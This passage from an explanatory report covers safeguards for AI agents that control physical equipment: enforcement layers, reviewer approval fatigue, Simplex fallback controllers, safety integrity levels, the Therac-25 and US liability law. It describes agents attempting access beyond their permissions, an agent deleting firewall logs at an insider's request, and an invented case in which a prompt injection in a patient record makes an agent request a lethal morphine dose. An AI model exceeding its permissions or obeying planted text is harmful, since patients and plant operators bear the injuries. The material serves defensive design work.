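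Two simpler designs did worse. One ran the full checks only at approval and later confirmed only that the permission was genuine, unused and unexpired, which let 120 attacks through. The other required the excavator to be in exactly the same position as at approval. It stopped every attack but also refused 24 of the 120 legitimate requests because the position had changed by 4 millimetres, so a useful limit needs to allow some ordinary variation.

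The checks during the movement also reduced the maximum amount of soil that the excavator dropped on a site the operator had closed, from 1.23 to 0.33 cubic metres. With the checks, it dropped nothing there if the operator closed the site before the bucket began to empty.

All these results come from simulations, which paused the excavator while the software worked out how to stop it. A real machine would keep moving during that time. The design also assumes that an attacker can't send commands directly to the actuators, and a lot of older equipment wouldn't meet that condition.

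### Agents that read and workflows that write

An owner can avoid many of these problems by not letting the agent change equipment directly. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a system that looks after network equipment in hundreds of data centres. More than 20 agents read the state of the devices and diagnose faults. If a device needs a change, an agent requests a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and agents can't start that approval process.

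Every request from an agent passes through five layers of permission, which cover the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values in the request, and the circumstances, such as whether there is an open incident. An agent never gets more access than the person it works for.

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized changes in eight months. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra access and blocked them all. The agents regularly tried to use tools they didn't have, apparently because they hallucinated having access to them. The researchers therefore consider it essential to refuse anything that the rules don't explicitly permit. The system wrongly refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate requests, which is a little over one a day at about 450 operations a day.

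These are the company's own figures, and they count only changes that broke the rules. If an agent requested an approved playbook at a bad moment, the change would still count as authorized. The researchers also acknowledge that the person behind the agent must be logged in, which is awkward at night, and that the rules don't fully cover an agent that relies on another agent's output.

The system manages network devices rather than actuators, but a treatment plant could use the same arrangement. An agent could decide when a filter needs cleaning, and a fixed program would then open and close the valves in the right order, so the agent couldn't leave a valve open partway through the job.

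### What the security agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026) and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released this joint advice on May 1, 2026.

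One example is an agent that installs software patches and can write to almost any file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall's logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider has no right to delete them. Microsoft's rule that an agent never gets more access than the person it acts for would prevent the deletion.

The agencies also recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and receive credentials for powerful actions only when it needs them. A central service should check every request as it arrives. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated decision, as the simpler excavator design showed. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs.

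The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. They suggest sorting actions by likely impact and by how easily someone could reverse them. High-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, need a person's approval first. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept approval by several agents, but this is weak protection if the agents share a model, as the safety adviser in NRT-Bench showed.

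The risk of letting an agent dose insulin or chlorine depends on what else protects the patient or the water, so an owner should build limits into the pump itself before handing the task to an agent. Taken literally, the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would rule out such dosing. However, the agencies wrote mainly about office and business systems, and they refer plant owners to the December 2025 guidance on operational technology.

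### How many mistakes does a reviewer catch?

The main reason to require human approval is that a person can notice problems that no rule covers. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In the December guidance, CISA and its partners also warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They give no measurements of over-reliance, false alarms or lost skills.

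Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked its users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the requests.

That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore tested how often people stop a dangerous command. Hyrax, a software website that summarised the results, reports that the testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 937 of the same commands and missed 116.

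Anthropic used this test to justify a change to its own product. Trained plant operators might do better than people reviewing code, but approving small dose changes all day is similarly repetitive.

Suppose an agent at a plant sends 100 requests a day, one of which is wrong. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong requests, she approves 365 × (1 − *c*) wrong requests a year.

| Wrong requests caught | Wrong requests approved in a year |
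|---|---|
| 99% | about 4 |
| 90% | about 37 |
| 50% | about 183 |
| 13.6% | about 315 |
| 5% | about 347 |

A reviewer who catches nine out of ten wrong requests still approves one about every ten days. To catch more, she has to spend longer on each request. Reviews of 30 seconds each take 50 minutes a day, while reviews of five minutes, long enough to check the tank's own gauge and the recent doses, take more than eight hours.

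A second reviewer who also caught 90 per cent would reduce the number to about four a year if the two made their mistakes independently. They may not, because each may relax knowing the other is checking, and both may be looking at the same faulty reading. The dual approval in IEC 62443 makes most sense for a few serious commands.

Software could instead flag suspicious requests, so that the reviewer has fewer to check. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of wrong requests and 5 per cent of correct ones. If one of a day's 100 requests is wrong, the software will flag about five correct requests and, on most days, the wrong one. About 85 per cent of its alarms will be false, so after a few weeks the operator has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. CISA and its partners therefore advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

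An operator who only approves doses gets no practice choosing them and may eventually be unable to tell when one is wrong. Regularly running the plant by hand would help maintain that skill. CISA and its partners also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, or with their own eyes and ears.

### When approval helps

Approval helps most when requests are rare and serious, such as draining a tank for maintenance twice a year. The operator has time to walk over to the tank, has information that didn't come from the agent, and can refuse with little harm.

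People may also review a plan more carefully than a single step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but approve nearly all its individual requests. Many of those rejections may concern the user's preferences rather than danger. Still, the plant's operator could approve a plan for the day, such as 60 to 80 litres an hour until six o'clock, and the enforcement layer could block any command outside it. The enforcement layer must tie her approval to that exact plan, so that nobody can substitute another afterwards.

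Human approval only shifts the blame when the reviewer has no real chance to decide. If an operator gets 100 requests a shift, has a few seconds for each, and sees only the agent's own summary, the agent is making the decisions. After an accident, the plant can use the log to show that she approved the dose, even though nobody checked it.

A plant's owner could test whether operators check requests before approving them by occasionally adding wrong requests to the queue and counting how many they approve. The enforcement layer would block these requests even if an operator approved them. If operators approve most of the wrong requests, the plant should not count approval as a safeguard.

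### Do tight limits make the agent useless?

A plant manager could reasonably object that an agent with so many limits does little that a conventional controller couldn't. The objection is strongest for emergencies, because helping with rare faults is one of the main reasons to want an agent, and the right response to one may be outside the normal range.

The 2026 designs suggest that automatic limits hinder agents less than this implies. The trapped-ion filter rejected none of the 631 legitimate programs, and the agent designed its own experiments within the filter's limits instead of choosing from a fixed list. Waiting for people to approve actions may hinder agents more. Anthropic reports that business customers who let Claude Code work without asking each time submit about 25 per cent more code changes, although those customers chose the setting themselves and may differ in other ways.

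The owner can also widen the limits as evidence accumulates. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the Australian agency's advice to increase an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggests live monitoring and a way to halt the agent. The May guidance adds that owners should take autonomy back after failures.

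The dosing agent could begin by recommending doses. If experts review its first 300 recommendations and find none that would have done harm, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 100 are harmful. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless recommendations, or 125 days at one an hour. Both figures assume that future conditions resemble those in the test period, so good results in summer are weak evidence of safety in winter, and they are no evidence of safety against attacks. The owner would have to repeat the test after changing the AI model.

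However, some limits should stay fixed. The owner might at first keep the agent's doses between 60 and 80 litres an hour because nobody yet knows how well it chooses, and a good record is a reason to relax that range. But the limit of 100 litres an hour should stay regardless of the agent's record, because it is based on what the tank can tolerate.

In an emergency, a person at the plant, but not the agent itself, could widen the agent's range for a short time.

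### Harm inside the permitted range

No enforcement layer can stop every harmful action, because some are within the limits. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that their system can keep an agent within its permissions but can't ensure that it does the right thing. Wang and colleagues note that a program can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless experiment.

This happened three times with the sputtering machine. It ran a complete recipe on an empty holder because an operator had forgotten to load the glass and the machine has no sensor to detect that. The recipe for the first two mirrors passed every check, although it made each pair of layers 20 per cent too thick. The agent also used a rate measured on very thin ruthenium layers to make a thicker one, which was about 13 nanometres thick instead of 19.7.

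Before making any mirrors, the laboratory also found that the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the machine's configuration. A recipe could be correct according to the labels and still open the wrong valve, and the safety checks could not detect the error. At the treatment plant, the same mistake could make an agent add the wrong chemical at an acceptable rate.

Penkov and colleagues caught the bad mirrors by measuring them. A person entered the results, and the agent could not alter them. An independent measurement of the outcome can reveal errors that no check on commands would find, but only after the machine has acted. Finding the errors late was acceptable in this case because the laboratory could remake the mirrors.

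The permitted range should therefore depend on how long an error could go unnoticed. Suppose the water needs 40 litres of the chemical an hour and the agent doses 100, which every check allows. If a laboratory test takes four hours to reveal the mistake, the agent will have added 240 litres too much. If the plant can tolerate an excess of only 60 litres, it needs either a test result within an hour or a dosing limit of 55 litres an hour.

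An enforcement layer also can't make an agent act. If the agent stops sending dosing commands, the layer has nothing to refuse, and untreated water flows through the plant.

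## What should the device do when the agent fails?

When an agent crashes, loses its connection or sends only commands that the enforcement layer refuses, something else has to run the equipment. Designers usually try to bring the equipment to a safe state, meaning it does no unacceptable harm if left alone for a stated time. Switching off is the wrong choice for some devices.

### How long can the device stay stopped?

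A room heater is the easy case because a thermostat cuts the power and the heater cools without anyone having to act. The pipes might freeze after a day or two of hard frost, but the owner has time to notice.

An insulin pump can also pause, and should if the patient's blood sugar is low. But during the pause her blood sugar starts to rise, and ketoacidosis can begin within hours. The safe length of a pause depends on the patient and on how much insulin is still working in her body, so the pump needs a timer to limit the pause as well as an off switch.

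A patient who depends on a pacemaker may lose consciousness within seconds if it stops, so it has to keep pacing through almost any fault.

In a chemical plant, cutting the power can make matters worse. If a reaction gives off heat, a power cut stops the feed but also the stirrer and the cooling pump, so the material already in the reactor keeps reacting without cooling or stirring. The plant needs an ordered shutdown that stops the feed first, keeps cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and only then releases the pressure and switches off.

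The right design depends on whether the device can safely stay stopped for as long as it takes someone to restore control. If so, it can be fail-safe, which means that it stops after a fault. Otherwise, it has to be fail-operational, which means that it keeps providing its essential function after a fault.

| Device | How long stopping is safe | Response to a failed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Room heater | Many hours | Switch off |
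| Insulin pump | A limited time that varies by patient | Pause briefly if needed, then give a preset background rate |
| Pacemaker, dependent patient | Seconds at most | Keep pacing |
| Chemical reactor | Not safe until the reaction dies down | Keep cooling, then shut down in order |

Fail-operational design is harder because the backup can also hurt people. For example, some Boston Scientific pacemakers switched permanently into a limited safety mode. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall of Boston Scientific pacemakers* explains that a pacemaker was meant to enter this mode only after three forced restarts within 48 hours. A manufacturing fault in some batteries made the switch more likely. According to the FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), the mode could not properly regulate some patients' hearts, and a pacemaker that enters it must be surgically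 replaced.

The first two reported deaths were in patients who depended on their pacemakers, as Cardiovascular Business' *FDA and Boston Scientific issue urgent alert about pacemaker failures* reported. By March 18, 2026, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. The notice doesn't give the number of injuries caused by lost pacing, but the backup evidently worked badly for some of the patients who needed it most. A manufacturer should test a backup on the most dependent patients and under the conditions that trigger it, which here included a weak battery.

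### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped to build the Therac-20, which had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to enforce safe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL gave more of this work to software and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection. After the accidents, related bugs turned up in the Therac-20's software too, but the hardware interlocks had kept them from injuring anyone. The two machines differed in other ways, but accident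 records rarely allow a more controlled comparison.

The Therac-25 couldn't detect its own overdoses. The concentrated beam overwhelmed its sensors, and Leveson and Turner found that the readings indicated a low dose. The operators had no other measurement to check, so the patients' injuries were the only real sign of how serious the problem was.

AECL's calculations were falsely reassuring. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. After the second accident, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. The company claimed that the repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

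Fixing the bugs one at a time did not make the machine safe either. AECL identified one software error after two overdoses in Texas, but a different error caused the last overdose, in Washington state. Leveson and Turner wrote that "there is always another software bug." The eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation, whatever the software has commanded.

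The owner of a water tank could easily repeat AECL's mistake. If an agent has kept the level steady for a year, the float switch may look like a part that costs money to maintain and never does anything. The switch should stay, and it should cut the pump's power directly instead of only sending a signal to the same computer. *The Therac-25*, a later article by Leveson, warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

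### A simple controller behind a complex one

A float switch can stop a pump, but it can't run a process that has to continue. The Simplex architecture, designed for such processes, combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. The title of Sha (2001), *Using simplicity to control complexity*, summarizes the idea. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

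With an AI agent as the complex controller, it would work as follows.

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. A monitor in the enforcement layer reads the state of the process. It works out whether the simple controller could still recover if the equipment carried out the command.
3. If recovery would still be possible, the command goes through.
4. If not, the monitor disconnects the agent and the simple controller takes over.
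5. The agent gets control back only when the process is well within its limits again.

The monitor has to switch before the process crosses a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. If the brakes slow the car by *a* metres per second every second, it can stop from speed *v* only if the distance to the wall is at least *v*²/2*a*. At 100 miles an hour with good brakes (*a* = 8), that is about 125 metres, so the monitor has to brake at that distance or earlier, even though nothing looks wrong yet.

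The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn above Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He couldn't respond to cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Similarly, an alarm that relies on an agent to respond doesn't help if the agent itself has failed.

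In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the arrangement around a small neural network that balanced a real pendulum upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked that the network's output was up to date and calculated an instability index, with 0 for perfect balance and 1 for the edge of the region from which the simple controller could certainly recover. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor then switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum. The monitor returned control to the network only once the index had fallen below 0.1.

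The monitor built by Nesti and colleagues checks only the pendulum's present state, so one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. The monitor should also predict the next state, but they left this out to save computing time, and the problem never arose in their tests. A precaution that needs less computing is to switch to the backup controller early, while the system is still a safe margin away from the point of no recovery. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes setting this margin from the fastest possible change in the process and the time between checks.

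Language models are too slow to replace the neural network in that experiment. The pendulum's control loop ran every 4 milliseconds, while the agents that controlled two small heaters took an average of 34 seconds to decide. An agent can instead adjust the targets of a conventional controller that runs continuously. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, rates this the best trade-off between guarantees and capability. If the agent fails, the controller is already operating the equipment.

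### Does Simplex suit language models?

The Simplex monitor doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the protection again when that controller changes. This matters for agents, whose models change often. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design for large general-purpose AI models because a system can use one without every safety claim depending on the model being right.

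*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious about applying older safety methods to language models, which fail through faulty reasoning and by departing from required procedures rather than through broken hardware or ordinary logic errors. How to adapt those methods remains an open question. This is a serious problem for an agent that writes reports or negotiates contracts, because a monitor would have to judge its words. It is much less serious for an agent that controls a water tank, because the monitor only has to measure the water level, regardless of why the agent let it rise.

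Two other limits apply even to a tank. First, switching back and forth between two controllers can make a process unstable even if each works well alone, and the survey found that researchers have hardly analysed this for switches that a language model triggers. Second, if the owner bought the agent to handle rare faults that defeat the old, simple controller, falling back to it during such a fault won't help much. The fallback then has to be a shutdown or a trained operator.

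The monitor can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the monitor or the simple controller, that protection is lost. Nesti and colleagues separated the two sides with software on one chip, which keeps many faults from spreading but doesn't protect against failure of the chip itself. *S3A* (2012) describes a stronger version that runs the monitor and the simple controller on a separate processor. It also reports that engineers have applied Simplex to pacemakers.

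### Is there enough time?

Any fallback works only if it finishes before the harm begins:

time to harm > detection time + decision time + actuation time.

Detection lasts until the monitor detects the problem or the operator learns of it. Decision is the time spent choosing a response. Actuation lasts until the equipment has physically changed, and closing a large valve can take longer than all of the computer's processing.

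Suppose a tank overflows at 3.2 metres and an alarm sounds at 2.6 metres. A pump has stuck on, and the water is rising by 2 millimetres a second. After the alarm sounds, the remaining 600 millimetres will fill in 300 seconds. The table compares an operator who has to walk to the valve with an automatic trip, a protective device that stops the flow without human action. The times are illustrative.

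| Stage | Operator | Automatic trip |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 70 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Decision | 120 seconds | 1 second |
| Actuation | 120 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 310 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Time left before overflow | None (10 seconds late) | 264 seconds |

If the operator could close the valve from the control room, she would save the 90-second walk and finish in 220 seconds. But she would lose that margin if several alarms sounded at once and she needed another 80 seconds to find the cause. A designer should therefore plan for the slowest plausible response time rather than the average one.

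By the same numbers, the water rises 72 millimetres in 36 seconds, so the float switch has to operate below 3.128 metres. If a second pump could also stick on and double the flow, the limit would fall to 3.056 metres. A switch at 3.0 metres would still leave 50 seconds in that case. The operator would have only 150 seconds after the alarm, which is too short to act in time from either place.

An owner can't assume that a person will have time to step in whenever an agent fails. A person is a reasonable backup for a slow process, such as the one at Oldsmar, where the chemical would have taken a day or more to affect the water supply. With a pacemaker, no one would have time to intervene before the patient was harmed.

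### How often can the agent rely on the trip?

Safety trips sometimes fail. A float can stick or a relay's contacts can weld together, and nobody finds out until the water reaches the switch. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, addresses this with safety integrity levels (SILs).

Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* separates what a safety function must do, such as stopping the pump at 3.0 metres, from how likely it must be to work. The safety integrity level (SIL) concerns that likelihood.

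| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion when the trip has to act. The middle column applies when demands are rare, at most one a year. The last column applies when they are more frequent, or when the protection works continuously. For rare demands,

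hazard frequency = demand frequency × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose a tank has a float switch whose probability of failure on demand is 0.005, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2. If the conventional controller lets the tank rise too high once in ten years, the owner can expect 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 floods a year, or one in 2,000 years. If an agent takes over and makes the same mistake once a year, the expected frequency with the same switch rises to 0.005 floods a year, or one in 200 years. Because the agent errs ten times as often, getting back to one flood in 2,000 years requires a switch that fails on only 0.0005 of demands, which is one level higher, SIL 3.

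If the agent errs every month, the formula no longer applies. It would give 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 floods a year, or one in about 17 years, which is too pessimistic. The 0.005 is an average that depends on how often the switch is inspected. For example, if a switch develops a hidden fault once in 100 years and a technician tests it every year, each fault lasts half a year on average, so the switch is out of order 0.5 per cent of the time. But if the agent causes a high level every month, the building would usually flood before the technician found the fault. If the owner then repairs the switch, each fault causes at most one flood, so the frequency is about one in 100 years.

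Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that when demands are frequent, engineers instead use the number of dangerous failures per hour, which is equivalent to the hazard rate. One fault in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which only meets safety integrity level (SIL) 1. The same switch drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1 because the agent calls on it too often, and yearly tests no longer help much.

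Owners won't know in advance how often a new agent will place demands on the safety system. A year without a trip shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that demands come less than about three times a year. Showing that they come less than once a year takes three years without a trip, or one year at three similar plants. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Until owners have that evidence, they should plan for frequent demands and count every trip as an error by the agent or the process, even if the trip worked perfectly.

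### When the trip shares the agent's sensor

The calculation also assumes that the agent's mistake and the trip's failure are unrelated. If both use the same level sensor and it sticks, the agent keeps filling the tank and the trip doesn't stop it. Suppose a stuck sensor causes only 5 per cent of the demands. The trip fails in all of those and in 0.5 per cent of the rest, so its probability of failure on demand becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 0.055. That is 11 times the earlier figure and again only SIL 1, and a more reliable relay would hardly reduce it because most of the failures come from the shared sensor.

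Engineers call this a common-cause failure. IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) includes a method for estimating the effect of such failures in hardware. The Therac-25's saturated sensors and the false readings at Natanz show why the estimate matters.

A second sensor of the same type adds limited protection because dirt or a design error can affect both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. The tank could use a float and a pressure gauge. Having one language model check another's reading of the same gauge would be inadequate because both would depend on that gauge.

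When two sensors disagree, the monitor has to act without knowing which is right. For the tank, it can use the higher reading, because stopping the pump early does little harm. For an insulin pump, neither reading is safe to assume for long, because too much insulin and too little are both dangerous. The pump can stop making automatic corrections, return to the patient's background rate and prompt the patient for a fingerstick test.

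### The FDA's advice on closed loops

Medicine already has machines that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically, such as ventilators, anaesthesia machines and insulin systems. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises their manufacturers on what should happen when the automation fails. Most of this non-binding advice would also suit a device that an agent controls, although it was not written for AI agents and little of it is specific to machine learning.

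The guidance defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when a fault stops its automatic control. For example, if a sensor comes loose while a machine is delivering a drug, the machine can alert the clinician and continue at a preset rate, which is called a fail-operational response. OpenAPS, the patient-built insulin system, responds similarly when its temporary commands expire.

Sensors need particular care because a closed loop acts on whatever they report. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider delays, drift, interference from other treatments, and how the controller responds to poor or missing data. Some devices should detect a faulty sensor and switch to a spare or to a fallback mode. A standalone monitor that is accurate enough for a nurse, who can also look at the patient, may be too inaccurate for a closed loop.

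Automatic control can hide a patient's decline. If a ventilator keeps adding oxygen as a patient's lungs fail, the blood oxygen reading stays normal and no alarm sounds. When the ventilator reaches its maximum, the reading suddenly drops, and the clinician has to take over a patient who may have been deteriorating for an hour. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving and warn the user when it stays at its limit longer than expected.

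When a clinician takes over, she needs to know why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received, how the vital signs have changed and how to correct the fault. The manufacturer should allow for her reaction time and test whether users can do what the fallback requires. The device must not obstruct the takeover.

A message such as "agent unavailable" would meet none of those needs. The device should store the doses and readings itself so that it can show them even if the agent's server is down. At home at night, nobody may be awake to take over, so either the preset rate has to be safe until the patient wakes up or the alarm has to wake someone.

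### Lost connections and old readings

When a device receives no commands, it can't determine from that alone whether the agent has chosen to keep the current setting or has crashed. The usual solution is a watchdog, a timer that triggers the fallback unless a regular signal resets it. The agent should send that signal only after it has read the sensors and completed a decision. If a separate program sends the signal every ten seconds, it may continue long after the agent has stopped working.

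Data can be old even when the connection is fine. The device should stamp each reading with the time it was measured, because the time of arrival can make an old reading look new. If a patient's glucose is falling by 3 milligrams per decilitre a minute, then 20 minutes after a reading of 120 she may be at 60, which is too low. An agent that treated the 120 as current might add insulin. The pump should refuse any increase in insulin based on a reading older than a set age.

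A stuck sensor is harder to catch because it keeps sending the same value with a new timestamp. Real measurements usually vary a little, so a reading that stays exactly the same for an hour is suspicious. Checking for this takes almost no computation, but it wouldn't catch an attacker who replays a recording of normal readings.

### Taking control away and giving it back

A manual override should work at the equipment, without relying on the network or the agent. Once an operator takes over, the controller should reject the agent's commands until she releases the override, or the agent may keep reversing her changes. But the override shouldn't disable the float switch, since the operator can make mistakes too.

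Returning control to the agent deserves as much care as taking it away. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep the backup in control until a release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the process is safe again. An unlatched system works well for an aircraft whose pilot has woken up, but less well for an agent, because a normal water level doesn't show that whatever made the agent fail has been resolved.

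For the tank, the owner could restore the agent in four steps.

1. Save the logs and find out, if possible, why the agent failed.
2. Restart it from a clean copy, without the notes or messages that may have misled it, and give it current readings.
3. Let it recommend setpoints for a time while the PLC stays in control.
4. Return its permission to change the setpoint when a person agrees and the level is well within its limits.

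The agent also needs a record of what people did while it was down. If a nurse gave a patient 4 units of insulin by hand during the fault, a restarted agent that had only the patient's high glucose reading might order the same dose again. The FDA recommends that a device ask the user for this information before it resumes automatic control, so that its safety limits account for treatment given by hand.

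### Attackers who want the fallback

An attacker can exploit the fallback itself. If a plant shuts down whenever its monitor detects something suspicious, an attacker can stop production by triggering the monitor, without taking control of the plant. The intruders behind Triton apparently shut down a plant without meaning to, and a false alarm probably caused the Abbott ICD to switch to its backup mode.

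The monitor in *S3A* watches the computer's behaviour as well as the physical process, so it can catch an intruder before the process is affected. But every added signal can also cause false alarms. Shutdowns and restarts carry their own risks in many plants, and operators who have seen several needless shutdowns may be tempted to bypass the monitor.

The best defence is to make the response fit the evidence. If the agent sends a strange message or has a command refused, it should lose only that command. If this happens repeatedly, the device should suspend the agent while the conventional controller keeps the process running. Only a physical measurement, such as water at 3.0 metres, should trip the equipment. An attacker who fools the agent with a prompt injection could then deprive the owner of the agent for a day, but the water would still flow.

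A fallback works only if the owner can tolerate it for as long as an attacker can keep triggering it. An owner can tolerate a conventional controller that holds the tank level at 2.0 metres, though it may waste some electricity. A pacemaker mode that ends in surgery is not a tolerable fallback, so no outside message should be able to start it.

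## Who is liable when an agent's command causes harm?

A patient injured by an AI agent's command has to sue the people and companies behind the agent, because software is not a legal person and owns nothing. Under American law she could have a claim against any of them, and the hospital and the company that sold the agent would probably face the greatest risk of liability. This is a prediction from general legal rules, since there appears to be no published court decision about an agent that injured someone by misdirecting a medical device.

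In an invented case, a woman recovering from surgery receives morphine through an infusion pump at 1 milligram an hour. Her hospital bought an agent from a small vendor, which rents the AI model from a large developer. The hospital itself connected the agent to the pump. Her record includes a letter from another clinic, which contains a sentence that a stranger wrote to mislead AI models. The agent reads it and requests 10 milligrams an hour. A nurse sees only the words "dose adjusted to care plan" and approves. The pump accepts the command because the hospital left the pump's upper limit at a value meant for intensive care. The patient stops breathing and suffers permanent brain damage.

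### What the patient would have to prove

State law governs most injury claims in the United States, so details vary, but the three main routes are well established.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused her injury. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

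*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose setting suitable dose limits for each ward would have cost the hospital $10,000 a year and prevented a 1 in 500 yearly chance of a $10 million injury. The expected saving is $20,000 a year, twice the cost, so leaving the limits out was negligent. Juries seldom calculate like this, but lawyers on both sides argue about the cost of the precaution, the probability of the injury and its severity.

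A product defect claim concerns the product, not the company's conduct. In many states, the patient proves a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. For the agent, the alternative design could be an enforcement layer that blocks any tenfold increase.

Failure to warn applies when a company doesn't tell users about a danger they needed to know about. With medical products, the company usually has to warn the clinician rather than the patient. Even if the vendor warned the hospital that text in a record could mislead the agent, that warning doesn't always excuse a design the vendor could easily have made safer.

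### The pump maker, Riegel and Lohr

The patient would argue that a safe pump should flag a sudden tenfold increase in morphine. The pump maker would reply that it had supplied an adjustable limit, that the hospital had set the limit badly, and that nobody had asked whether an AI agent could be connected. This defence is reasonable but weaker for a recent pump, because the FDA advises manufacturers to plan for a hostile hospital network.

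The maker might also try to have the claim dismissed before trial. In 1976 Congress barred states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from, or add to, federal ones. A jury's verdict can count as a state requirement. Whether the bar applies depends largely on how the device reached the market, as two Supreme Court cases show.

*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker that failed, allegedly because of a defective wire, and left Lora Lohr needing emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker as substantially equivalent to an older device, after a type of review that took about 20 hours on average. The Supreme Court let her claims go ahead because the FDA had only compared the pacemaker with the older device and had not set safety requirements for its design.

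*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, which took about 1,200 hours on average, and the manufacturer had to make it almost exactly as approved. The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that a state jury couldn't demand a different design or label.

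*Riegel* still allows parallel claims, in which the state duty matches a federal one. For example, if the FDA had approved a pump with a fixed dose limit and the company shipped it without that limit, an injured patient could sue.

Hospital infusion pumps normally reach the market by clearance, so the patient in the example is in Lohr's position and her claim against the pump maker would probably survive. Pacemakers and ICDs generally need premarket approval today, so a patient whose ICD carried out a stranger's command could have a harder case than hers, even though the FDA had examined his device more closely. The law is less settled for devices such as the insulin pumps that accept outside controllers, because the FDA wrote specific rules for that class without requiring premarket approval.

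The patient can't sue the pump maker simply for violating section 524B, the federal law on cyber devices, because only the government can enforce it directly. She could use the violation to support a state-law claim, but its weight would depend on the state.

### The agent's vendor and the model's developer

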